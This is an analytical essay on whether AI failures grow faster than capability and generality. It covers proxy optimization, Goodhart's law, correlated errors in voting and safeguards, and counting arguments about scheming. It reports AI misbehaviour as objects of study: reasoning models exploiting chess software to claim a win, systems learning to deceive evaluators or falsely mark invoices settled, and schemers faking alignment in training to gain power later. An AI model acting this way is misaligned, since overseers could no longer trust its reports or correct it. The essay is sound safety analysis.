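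The same thing happens to any omitted attribute. As long as well-being is above its floor, the system can lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise revenue, and score higher, so it has not yet reached its highest score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell conclude that if the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state.

That needn't be a disaster, since the floor might be acceptable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which true utility falls below any level we choose. The first is that every sufficiently extreme state of the world is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level u, the set of states with C ≤ 0 and utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded.) This tends to hold when each attribute adds less utility, relative to its cost, as it increases. The second is that at least one attribute omitted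 from the proxy has a low enough floor. The theorem applies to any method of optimization, and even to a proxy that omits only one attribute out of a hundred. But the proxy must stay fixed, and the system must keep optimizing it. We also can't infer from the theorem how soon the harm begins.

The recommender example also gives Grace some support. Suppose the designers include diversity and well-being in the proxy at half their proper weight. The system then stops at about 6.3 for revenue and engagement quality and 3.2 for the other two, and true utility is 19 out of 20. At a tenth of the proper weight, true utility is 15.5. So in this example a moderate error reduces true utility only slightly. But the result depends on the shape of the constraint. If the attributes traded one for one and the proxy were a weighted sum, the system would put everything into the attributes with the highest weight,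 even if that weight were only slightly higher than the others.

### Does the theorem prove too little?

One of the paper's referees, in comments in NeurIPS's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), summarized the theorem as showing roughly that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if some arbitrarily bad state exists, which makes the result sound less surprising.

The philosopher Sven Neth makes a similar criticism in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The paper describes a world with two attributes, happiness and beauty, whose sum is true utility. If both start at 2, the total is 4. A system that maximizes happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is slightly better than the starting point. The loss is limited because beauty cannot fall below zero. If both had started at 3, the same optimization would have made things worse.

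Neth also finds the theorem's first condition too strict. It excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, yet optimizing a proxy can be harmful even under such a limit. He suggests replacing it with a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today and that every possible state in which it hits the floor is worse than today. If this condition holds and optimization settles on a final state, people end up worse off than they started.

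This condition is easier to judge, because we can ask whether any amount of advertising revenue would make up for having no community well-being. If none would, a system that maximizes revenue without limit will eventually do harm, though the harm need not be unlimited.

### Remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two remedies and a combination of them. The first is for the system to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is safe but can be useless, as in the recommender example, where all the resources are in use at the start and the system can't improve anything without taking from diversity or well-being. It is also hard to tell a system to preserve many things that nobody has written down.

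The other remedy is for people to revise the proxy at regular intervals or switch the system off. If the system might waste resources, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately, because it could wreck well-being for a tiny gain in revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore consider an efficient system, which takes from omitted attributes only as much as it needs to raise the others. People put the attributes that currently matter most, relative to the resources they require, into the proxy, let the system run briefly, and choose again. In the example, people should start with revenue and engagement quality and stop when all four attributes reach 5. Each round improves the outcome as long as the system doesn't change the world faster than people can respond.

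Under the combined remedy, the system trades only between the attributes that matter most and least at the margin and holds everything else constant. Repeating this often enough leads to the best possible state.

Neth objects that people would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and they used a proxy only because they couldn't do that. He prefers the modest rule of optimizing until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better proxy. This rule works only if people notice the decline and the system lets them switch it off.

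### Goodhart's law in general-purpose systems

The idea behind these results is Goodhart's law, which comes from economics and holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Maier, Maier and David (2025) apply it to general-purpose AI in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that developers can't fully express what they want as a formula, and that training wouldn't produce a system that followed the formula perfectly anyway, because data, model size and computing power are limited.

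A developer might rank thousands of candidate models by proxy score and keep only those at the top. Each score is the model's true value plus a discrepancy. The top models are mostly good ones if extreme true values are more common than extreme discrepancies. When extreme discrepancies are more common, selecting harder increasingly picks models with misleading scores. It then stops helping, and in the worst cases it makes the chosen models worse without limit. Mathematicians have proved such results only for particular families of probability distributions.

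Maier and colleagues call the harmful case a "plausible default" for general-purpose systems, because the discrepancy can grow in any of the many respects the proxy ignores. Nobody can calculate in advance the point at which optimization becomes harmful, since that would require a formula for the true goal. Maier and colleagues therefore want developers to limit optimization on principle, for example by stopping training early.

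But a large number of omissions doesn't by itself make extreme discrepancies common. Suppose the true value and n discrepancies are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Then each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, 1/(n+1) points of true value, or a tenth of a point with nine discrepancies. Optimization is inefficient in this case, but it still helps. It does harm only if the discrepancies have a different distribution or are related to the true value. They are related in the recommender's case, because it raises its score by reducing the attributes that the proxy omits.

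Wang and Huang give a reason to expect more omissions as agents gain tools. Suppose evaluators can run two checks per tool and 40 percent of tool pairs interact. They can then check at most 71 percent of the quality dimensions of an agent with 10 tools, 42 percent with 20 tools and 10 percent with 100. More generally, this share shrinks towards zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

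Wang and Huang also claim that agents will game their evaluations more severely as those evaluations cover less. Their proof shows that partial checking distorts how an agent divides its effort, but not that less checking distorts it more. In their model, only the checks make an agent depart from its owner's priorities, so an agent that nobody checked would divide its effort exactly as its owner wanted.

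### Generality and capability

The argument from interactions depends on generality. Giving an assistant more tools also creates more pairs of tools that can interact, even if none of its tasks becomes harder.

The argument from many requirements depends on capability. Booking simple trips in a hundred countries needn't add requirements to any one trip, but a system that can manage a year-long project must meet far more requirements for the project to succeed. Capability also helps the system meet each requirement, so greater capability can raise or lower the error ratio.

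Harm from an incomplete goal depends on both how capable a system is and how general it is. A conventional chess program is extremely good at pursuing a goal that omits almost everything people care about, but it can only move pieces on a board. Reasoning models told to beat a chess engine could do more than move pieces, and Maier and colleagues report that some exploited flaws in the game's software to register a win. A weak general assistant could affect many things its goal omits but lack the capability to ruin them. The danger that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe requires a system capable enough to optimize its incomplete goal to the limit and general enough to affect what that goal omits.

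## The case that failures grow more slowly

Suppose the office assistant sometimes reads 3 April as 4 March. It then schedules meetings for the wrong day, pays invoices too early and books flights for the wrong month. The developer can fix all three problems by correcting the way the assistant reads dates. A company with separate programs for meetings, payments and travel might have to find and fix the same mistake three times.

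People who expect a growth exponent below 1 can cite this kind of reuse. They can also argue that extra parts catch errors as well as cause them, and that nobody can build a very capable system without getting its goals mostly right.

### One repair, many tasks

Suppose a system has 10 skills, one of them faulty, and each pair of skills makes up one task. There are 45 tasks, and the nine that use the faulty skill fail. A larger system with 20 skills, two of them faulty, has 190 tasks. Each faulty skill appears in 19 tasks, and one task uses both, so 37 tasks fail.

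| | 10 skills, 1 faulty | 20 skills, 2 faulty | 20 skills, 1 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 45 | 190 | 190 |
| Failing tasks | 9 | 37 | 19 |
| Share of tasks that fail | 20% | 19.5% | 10% |
| Faults per 100 tasks | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Tasks restored by one repair | 9 | 18 | 19 |

When the system grows from 10 skills to 20 and the faults from one to two, every side of the debate can claim support. Failure growth looks slower when measured by faults, because the number of faults per task has halved and each repair restores twice as many tasks. But users notice failing tasks, and the share of tasks that fail has hardly changed. Working tasks rise from 36 to 153 and failing tasks from 9 to 37, a growth exponent of 0.98. Those who expect failures to grow faster can point out that doubling the skills produced about four times as many failing tasks.

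The exponent of 0.98 is the right one for the error ratio because it is based on error cases, not faults. So reuse alone doesn't make failures grow more slowly. The share of failing tasks is roughly 1 − (1 − f)², where f is the fraction of faulty skills, so it falls only if f does. If the larger system has one faulty skill, 10 percent of its tasks fail and the exponent is 0.48.

Reuse does give developers a better chance of lowering f. If people perform every task once a week, a single faulty skill causes nine failures a week in the small system and 19 in the large one. The large system's developer is therefore likely to hear about the fault sooner and has more to gain from fixing it. If 190 separate programs did the same work and 37 were broken, the developer would have to make 37 repairs instead of two.

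There are also reasons to think f might not fall. New skills have had less testing than old ones, so a system that keeps adding skills may always have some that are faulty. A wider system may also take on tasks that need more skills. If each task used five skills and two of the 20 were faulty, 45 percent of tasks would fail.

Sharing also spreads damage. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a silent memory error that corrupts a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, causing systematic misclassifications. Changing a model can also affect behavior the developer didn't mean to change. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and the models began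 to behave badly in many unrelated areas. A developer who fixes how the assistant reads dates therefore has to check that nothing else broke.

### A vote among three copies

Error correction is a more ambitious way to get an exponent below 1. John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952 lectures, published in 1956) showed how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail.

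The simplest version gives the same input to three copies of a machine and accepts any answer that at least two of them produce. Suppose each copy is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7 percent, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 percent. The majority is therefore wrong 2.8 percent of the time. In general, if each copy is wrong with probability η, the majority is wrong with probability

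3η² − 2η³

The benefit increases as the copies become more accurate. If each is wrong 1 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time. Engineers call a version of this arrangement triple-modular redundancy, and Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) analyzed it for computers. Each copy can be a whole machine or a part as small as an adder.

The counter that tallies the votes can also fail. If it is wrong 1 percent of the time, the error in the first example rises from 2.8 to 3.7 percent. Putting three such results to another vote reduces the error to 1.4 percent, but further rounds never get it below about 1.03 percent because the last counter can also make mistakes. If counters are wrong more than one time in six, repeated voting eventually makes the answer no better than a coin toss.

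Von Neumann got past this limit by replacing every wire with a bundle of wires. The machine treats a bundle as "yes" if at least 93 percent of its wires are active and as "no" if at most 7 percent are. With parts that fail 0.5 percent of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3 percent of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 malfunctions in two or three operations out of ten billion. Each extra thousand wires cuts the malfunction rate to roughly a tenth.

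Suppose a machine has to perform ten times as many operations. Adding about a thousand lines to each bundle makes each operation a tenth as likely to malfunction, so the expected number of malfunctions stays the same while successes grow tenfold, giving a growth exponent of 0.

Redundancy takes a great deal of hardware. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors, which he considered impractical at the time. The parts also have to be fairly reliable. In his construction, if they fail more than about 1 percent of the time, larger bundles can't reduce the risk of malfunction below a certain level.

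### Errors that come together

All of this depends on errors being independent. Von Neumann stated this condition and worried about it. He warned that in a machine with feedback, a signal can return to the part that sent it, so that the machine stores a mistake and keeps repeating it. His design avoids this by shuffling the wires in each bundle. He also called it unrealistic to assume that every part fails with the same fixed probability, whatever its inputs and history.

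Voting can even raise the error rate if the copies' errors aren't independent. Suppose three copies are each wrong 10 percent of the time, but whenever one is wrong, exactly one other is wrong too. Each of the three pairs fails together 5 percent of the time, so the majority is wrong 15 percent of the time, and the company would have done better with a single copy.

Software engineers have known since the 1980s that it is hard to make programs fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defense program, and their versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write code. The 48 versions that passed 200 initial tests were each run on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed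 on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

Many of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Switching to another programming language or another company's AI did not reliably remove the mistake.

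Ron and colleagues still recommend voting because it reduced the average number of failures from 387 per version to 131 per group of three. But independent versions with the same failure rates would have averaged less than one failure per group. Much of the improvement came because the other two members of a group could usually outvote one very bad version, which had 10,469 failures, more than half the total. The other 47 versions averaged about 173 failures, not far above the 131 for groups of three.

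Similar problems appear when language models answer questions or solve programming tasks:

- *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement in reliability that independent errors would have allowed.
- In a test on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time.
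- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas errors among human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

The legal comparison is a little unfair to voting, since the 15 models include weaker ones and a user may not know in advance which model is best. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote couldn't identify which one was right.

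*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are both wrong, which is the most worrying result for the argument that failures grow more slowly. If this continues, voting will remove a smaller share of errors as models improve. Some of the agreement might come from mistakes in the answer keys, though, because accurate models will tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

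Error correction is therefore partly at odds with the argument from shared skills. If one AI model both writes and checks the company's payments, a single repair can improve both jobs, but the model can also misread a date when writing a payment and misread it again when checking. The company can make the errors more independent by using a different kind of check, such as comparing each payment date with the supplier's contract, but it then has to maintain two systems and loses some of the savings from reuse.

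### When safeguards share a weakness

Developers of advanced AI increasingly rely on defense in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can work when another fails. Dung and Mai show how much this protection depends on the safeguards failing independently. If ten safety techniques each fail 10 percent of the time, independently, the chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10 percent, the same as with a single technique.

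The calculation gives far too low a risk if even a few situations defeat every technique. Suppose that 1 percent of situations defeat all ten, and that the techniques fail independently in the rest. Each technique still fails 10 percent of the time overall, but the chance that all ten fail is now about 1 percent, a hundred million times higher than if their failures were fully independent. Adding an eleventh technique with the same weakness would barely reduce that chance.

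Dung and Mai examined seven methods for making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, to see how much the methods' weaknesses might overlap. They checked each method against seven conditions in which it might fail, such as a system pretending early in training to share its developers' goals. Three methods that are easy to add to today's systems have nearly the same weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger system. Six of the seven methods are vulnerable if good behavior in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

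Other combinations look better, such as debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose a system that is only pretending. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that these two methods share only one of the seven weaknesses, the failure of good behavior to carry over.

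These are judgments about which conditions could cause trouble, not measured failure rates. Two methods can share a weakness and still fail on different occasions. Some of the assessments are also uncertain. For instance, iterated amplification, in which people break tasks into parts for AI systems to solve, is listed in the summary table as having no special weakness to deception or collusion, but according to the discussion it may be prone to both. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it is a good reason to measure how often safeguards fail together.

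### Does a working system tend to be safe?

Some safety might come without any effort on safeguards, if systems with badly wrong goals or beliefs don't work. Yudkowsky debated this idea on October 27, 2013 with Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist and now the head of Anthropic. They were discussing the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky was a research fellow. MIRI (2014) published an edited and partly paraphrased transcript.

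Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose real goal is to produce smiles. At first it can do this only by making people happy, and its programmers watch it succeed 10,000 times. Then it becomes powerful enough to make smiling faces directly, covers the world with them and stops making anyone happy.

Steinhardt thought a system that depended on superficial patterns would be far too dysfunctional to get that powerful, because the world changes all the time and the system would break down much earlier. Amodei found it strange that an AI could understand in detail what makes people smile and still have such a crude goal. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would know the difference between happiness and a smiley face, and that it was the programmers who had misunderstood. MIRI's summary lists the disagreement as unresolved.

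Amodei then suggested that many potentially dangerous AIs would fail because of mistaken beliefs about the world and never become a threat, so being safe might be correlated with actually working. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the correlation existed only because an AI has to work in order to be safe, and that an AI could work without being safe.

To see what follows from Yudkowsky's answer, suppose that developers build 100 systems, that 50 of them work, and that 10 of those 50 are safe. If no broken system is safe, then 10 percent of all the systems are safe, compared with 20 percent of the working ones. Safety is then correlated with working, as Amodei claims, but 40 of the 50 systems that people might use are unsafe.

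The claim that a safe AI has to work also depends on what "safe" means. It is true if "safe" means that an AI can be trusted with great power and will use it well. In the everyday sense, an assistant that crashes whenever anyone opens it is safe. Yudkowsky used the everyday sense just before making this claim, when he said that AIs had so far been too weak to destroy the world because they understood it so poorly. In that sense, an AI could become more dangerous as it works better, and the correlation would be negative.

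Whether a working AI has to be safe depends on what "working" means. An assistant can pay every invoice correctly while leaking the company's files, so in a narrow sense it works without being safe. But if "working" means the company is happy to keep using it, the assistant has to avoid any harm the company would notice. Amodei's correlation is plausible for these visible harms, but Yudkowsky's objection holds for hidden ones.

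### Can reality correct values?

Yudkowsky had another reason for thinking that values are more fragile than beliefs. With beliefs, he said, "reality bites back". If the assistant believes a delivery is coming on Thursday and the truck arrives on Wednesday, it has evidence that it was wrong. But if its goal is to empty the inbox by any means, no email it receives will be evidence against that goal. In his example, a system that maximizes paperclips doesn't learn from experience to maximize something else.

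This is hard to dispute as a claim about a system learning on its own, although contact with reality corrects fewer beliefs than Yudkowsky's phrase suggests, because it corrects only those the system tests. If the assistant believes that an old client has moved to Spain and never writes to him, it could stay wrong forever. A false belief about a rare disaster could also last for years without causing any trouble.

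But people are part of the assistant's reality, and they can correct its values as well as its beliefs. When it deletes unanswered mail to empty the inbox, customers complain and the developer changes its training. Steinhardt made a similar point in the conversation. He agreed that facts alone don't determine what an AI should value, but thought developers could tie its values to something that provides feedback. He gave the example of systems that watch an expert drive and infer which kinds of road the driver prefers.

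Yudkowsky doubted that feedback would teach the right thing. An AI that accurately predicts what people approve of must also learn how to fool them, since people sometimes approve of things only because they have been fooled. Training it to win approval could therefore reward deception. For example, if a manager judges the assistant by the number of invoices it marks as settled, it might learn to mark unpaid invoices as settled.

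People's feedback can correct an AI system's values only to the extent that people can tell good results from results that only look good. They can reliably check whether a meeting is in the calendar, but their feedback on whether a ten-year business plan is wise may come too late to be useful. If general systems take on more work that is hard to judge in time, correction will get weaker as the systems become more capable.

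### The robot that destroys dust

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later gave a more detailed reason to expect safety and usefulness to go together. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), he argued that in practice developers work on a system's goals and capabilities together. He objected to the idea that they first build an extremely intelligent system and then have to give it the right goals before some deadline.

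In a simple device like a thermostat, the metal strip that bends with temperature provides both something like a goal, keeping the room steady, and the ability to achieve it. Systems that learn by trial and error start by acting almost at random. Feedback from their developers then makes their behavior both more purposeful and more competent.

Garfinkel's main example is a robot that cleans houses. If its developers reward it only for removing dust, it may throw away dusty valuables and tear open the sofa to get at the dust inside. The developers would notice this in simulation long before the robot became superintelligent, and nobody would buy it. To make a useful robot, the developers need better ways of teaching it what people want, such as having it learn from human feedback or from watching people clean. Progress in giving systems the right goals is therefore a bottleneck for building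 systems that anyone wants to use.

The interviewer asked whether this would still be true of a more general robot. Garfinkel saw no reason why it shouldn't be. The robot might also shop, answer email and help plan a military invasion, but its developers would still have to shape its goals to make it competent at each task.

This is a good reply to the worry that a brilliant machine will suddenly turn out to want only paperclips. It also gives a reason for the error ratio to fall, since developers will discard or fix many bad systems before anyone uses them. But this filter catches only the problems that people can see. Suppose developers build 100 cleaning robots and 100 city-planning systems, and 30 of each have good goals. Of the other 70 robots, 60 have visibly bad goals and 10 have subtly bad ones. Developers discard the 60, and 10 of the remaining 40 have bad goals. Bad results are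 harder to recognize in city planning, so suppose that only 20 of the planning systems have visibly bad goals and 50 have subtly bad ones. Developers discard the 20, and 50 of the remaining 80 have bad goals.

Garfinkel raises this problem himself and calls it an "unhappy valley". Developers might get good enough at teaching goals to produce a city planner that seems sensible but still has the wrong goals, and people might not notice. He adds that someone who wanted to cause destruction might keep developing a system that any normal buyer would reject. A robot with good goals could also burn the house down by accident, as human cleaners occasionally do.

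### When conditions change

A system with the wrong goal can also pass every test if no test includes a case where that goal changes what it does. Suppose the office assistant learns to pay invoices at a company where every invoice is genuine. "Pay every invoice" and "pay every genuine invoice" lead to the same payments, so 10,000 successful payments can't show which goal it has learned. If it learned to pay every invoice, it will pay the first forged one that arrives.

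Garfinkel accepts that this can happen even if goals and capabilities develop together, and Yudkowsky makes the same point with his story about smiles. Yudkowsky said that after 1,000 good draws from a barrel, he would trust the next one. He didn't think a superintelligent system would be another draw from the same barrel, because its new abilities would change so many conditions at once.

A more general system meets more new situations, and each one could reveal a bad goal that has been harmless until then. But its developers can also train it in more varied situations. For example, if 1 percent of an assistant's training invoices were forged and it paid every invoice, it would make about 100 wrong payments in 10,000, and its developers would probably notice. Varied training lowers the error ratio if it covers new situations faster than users find them.

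How suddenly conditions change also matters. Garfinkel expects AI to become more capable and more general fairly gradually, so that mild versions of a problem appear before disastrous ones and developers have time to respond. Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if AI disasters grew in steps that people could plot on a chart. He expected the decisive problems to come only after an AI had started to improve itself rapidly, when earlier, smaller failures might have taught developers little about the system they faced.

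## From possible failures to likely ones

An office assistant with 20 tools has 190 pairs of tools that could clash, but its owner can't tell from that number how many clashes to expect this year. People who expect failures to grow quickly often treat a large number of possible failures as evidence that failures will be frequent, while critics answer that most possible failures never happen.

Researchers have debated this in detail for scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can gain power later and pursue some goal of its own.

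### More goals for schemers

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith examines whether training will produce such systems. One reason to expect them is the counting argument. Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. A system that isn't scheming will score badly unless it wants gold coins, reward, or something closely correlated with them. A schemer can want almost anything, such as paperclips, because it will collect the coins anyway if it expects that to bring it power. Far more goals are therefore compatible with scheming than with not scheming, so other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

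The step from "more" to "likely" needs a further assumption, the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability. Without it, the odds that training selects a schemer are

(N₁ × p₁) / (N₂ × p₂)

where N₁ is the number of scheming goals, N₂ the number of other goals that score well, and p₁ and p₂ the average probability that training selects any one goal of each kind. Indifference makes p₁ and p₂ equal, so they cancel and only the numbers of goals remain. But if there are 1,000 scheming goals for every other goal, and training is 10,000 times less likely to select each of them, the odds are one to ten against a schemer.

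Carlsmith himself doubts the strict version of the argument. He notes that factories build cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts is a car. He also uses a made-up ratio of 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal. If each step of training can halve the set of remaining goals, selection against schemers equivalent to 100 extra steps would offset that ratio, and he understands that training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

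Carlsmith gives more weight to a vaguer version of the argument. There seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a strong reason to think training avoids them. He compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. The ratio is some evidence, but Bob may prefer Mexican food. He calls this "hazy" argument unprincipled and would like a better one.

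### The same argument about memorizing

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. A neural network can do well on its training examples by learning the general pattern or by memorizing the answers (overfitting). A network that has memorized the answers can give any answer to a new question, so there are far more ways to memorize than to learn the pattern. By the same logic, training should nearly always produce networks that memorize.

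One of their examples is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. A function can fit those 992 problems and give any answers at all to the rest of the 100 million possible ones. The share of such functions that get even half of the rest right is too small for ordinary mathematical software to compute. Yet networks trained on these examples generalize to new problems.

Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and little better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5 percent of new examples right, even though many bad networks lay close by.

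Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which treats every possible outcome as equally likely. A die could come to rest at any angle, but it almost never stops on a corner. If we divide the outcomes into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the principle gives every event a 50 percent chance. A defender might reply that indifference still works for goals, since a system's goal causes its behavior. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce a system with a separate part that stores its goal. They expect a collection of learned habits that people may find convenient to describe as a goal.

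Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. The parody is a good reply to the strict counting argument, but it can't support a figure that low, because removing one reason to expect schemers doesn't give us a reason to expect none. They would also need evidence that training steers away from schemers, and they offer some. For example, networks tend towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, while a schemer has to change its behavior abruptly when it sees a chance to escape. But they give this only a few lines and leave the details to a later essay.

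### Which things to count

Several people who replied to Belrose and Pope thought the two had counted the wrong things. A network has many adjustable numbers, and it can compute the same function with different values for them. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, argued that a simple function fixes only some of these numbers and leaves the rest free to vary.

Suppose a tiny network has 20 on-off switches. If a general pattern fixes five of them, the other 15 can take any position, so 32,768 settings produce that pattern. If a memorized list fixes 18 switches, only four settings produce it. Even 1,000 such lists would have only 4,000 settings in total, about an eighth as many as the pattern. Counting settings instead of functions therefore predicts that networks will generalize, so the parody doesn't apply to this version of the counting argument.

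It is less clear that this version favors schemers. One reader argued that it does, because "pursue whatever goal happens to be stored here" is a simpler design than "be helpful". The reader accepted that scheming takes more computation than honesty, since a schemer must track both the truth and its cover story. But the reader thought the extra computation might hardly matter in a system already powerful enough to plan and deceive.

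Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained a system on a video game in which the coin always lay at the right edge of the level. The system learned to run right instead of learning to collect the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this, even though astronomically many strange goals would still have fitted the training. This result is encouraging about ordinary mistakes, but less so about schemers, because they would collect the coin wherever it lay.

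*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) adds an old puzzle, Bertrand's paradox, to the debate. In the puzzle, a triangle with equal sides is drawn inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle, and then a random line is drawn across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is undefined until we specify how to choose the line. It is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point on a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

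In the discussion that followed, a critic replied that friendly goals would be a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any method of choosing, unless somebody built friendliness into it. The essay's author called this another counting argument, this time over methods of choosing, with the same flaw. The author noted that most possible genomes for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it no legs, yet evolution has produced legs without much trouble. The author granted that counts provide some evidence, but less of it the further they are from how developers train systems.

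So the count survives as one of two factors. The other is a probability measure, a rule that says how much of the total probability each set of cases gets. (Carlsmith notes that he uses "count" loosely for something like this.) For the office assistant, the expected number of failures is

E = N × r

where N is the number of possible failures and r is how often each one occurs on average. If N grows with the square of the successes while r stays the same, the growth exponent is 2. If r falls in proportion to the successes, the exponent is 1. The count of tool pairs gives us N and leaves r open.

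### How many conditions it takes

For ordinary software, engineers have evidence that bears on r. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, asked how many conditions had to coincide to trigger recorded failures. If a microwave oven fails only when someone selects high power and 20 minutes, the number is two. They analyzed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies, including these:

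| Software | Conditions that triggered the failures |
|---|---|
| Medical devices (109 recalls) | One or two in 97% of cases, never more than four |
| Mozilla browser and Apache server | One or two in more than 70% of cases, never more than six |
| Planning software for a NASA spacecraft | Tests of all pairs of values found over 80% of some types of bug and about half of others |
| Operating system calls in 15 commercial systems | A single value in more than 80% of cases |

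Across all the software reviewed, most failures needed only one condition and none needed more than six. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) had still not seen a fault that needed seven. In *Our Research Program*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn did this work, now bases the finding on thousands of failure reports, but makes the slightly weaker claim that "all, or nearly all" failures involve at most six variables.

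A limit of this kind changes how fast the dangerous combinations multiply.

| Features | Groups of one or two | Groups of up to six | Groups of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 210 | 60,459 | 1,048,575 |
| 40 | 820 | 4,598,478 | about 1.1 trillion |

The number of groups of features, counting groups of any size, grows exponentially with the number of features, k. But if a failure needs at most t conditions, only groups of up to t features matter, and the largest term in their count is about k^t/t!, where t! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to t. That growth is polynomial, because t stays fixed while k rises. Doubling the features from 20 to 40 multiplies the number of groups of any size by about a million, groups of up to six by 76, and groups of one or two by about four. Growth with an exponent of 6 would still be very bad, but most recorded failures need only a few conditions.

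The data also show that treating all possible failures as equally likely works badly for software. In a program with 20 inputs, each run contains 190 pairs of input values and 38,760 groups of six. If a group of six were as likely to trigger a fault as a pair is, failures that need six conditions would outnumber those that need two by about 200 to one, but they are rare in the records.

These records leave out failures that nobody noticed, and only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough detail for the analysis. The browser and server reports were sometimes unclear about which conditions mattered, so Kuhn and colleagues think some of the highest numbers may be too high.

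The limit on conditions also greatly reduces the number of tests needed. If each of 20 inputs can take ten values, there are 10^20 possible combinations, too many to test. But a single test covers 190 pairs of values, and one software tool can cover every pair in 180 tests. Covering every group of four might take 20,000. The number of tests grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so a program with 40 inputs needs only about a quarter more tests than one with 20. Such tests can also catch severe failures. A zero in one database field brought down the network of the warship USS Yorktown and disabled the whole ship.

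### Does this hold for trained systems?

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* gives the example of a fault that appears only when an altitude is 0 and a volume is below 2.2. Programmers write such conditions into the code explicitly, and few write a rule that depends on seven things at once, which may be why software faults involve so few conditions. A neural network learns its rules from data and can combine thousands of inputs, each with a small influence, so there is no obvious reason its failures should depend on at most six conditions.

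Kuhn and colleagues warn that their method suits inputs with a small number of discrete values. When an input can take many values, testers sort them into classes and assume that the program treats everything in a class alike. That assumption is reasonable for invoices under 1,000 dollars but much less safe for sentences, because an assistant that understands "Thursday works" could still misunderstand "Thursday's no problem, unlike last time". They also say the method may work less well when failures depend on the order of events, which could limit its use for agents, since their work is a long series of events.

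Still, many mistakes by trained systems look simple. When the assistant reads 3 April as 4 March, the failure requires only one condition, an ambiguous date. To find out whether such cases are typical, researchers could repeat the software exercise on AI systems by taking recorded failures, removing one condition at a time, and noting which conditions each failure depends on. Until someone has done that for a good sample, it is only a hopeful guess that NIST's limit of six applies to AI agents.

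### Long tails

Rare failures can matter even if each is very unlikely, provided there are enough of them. A distribution of failures has a long tail when many rare kinds make up a large share of the total. Here is an imaginary one for the office assistant:

| How often each kind occurs | Number of kinds | Requests that fail this way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 requests | 10 | 1% |
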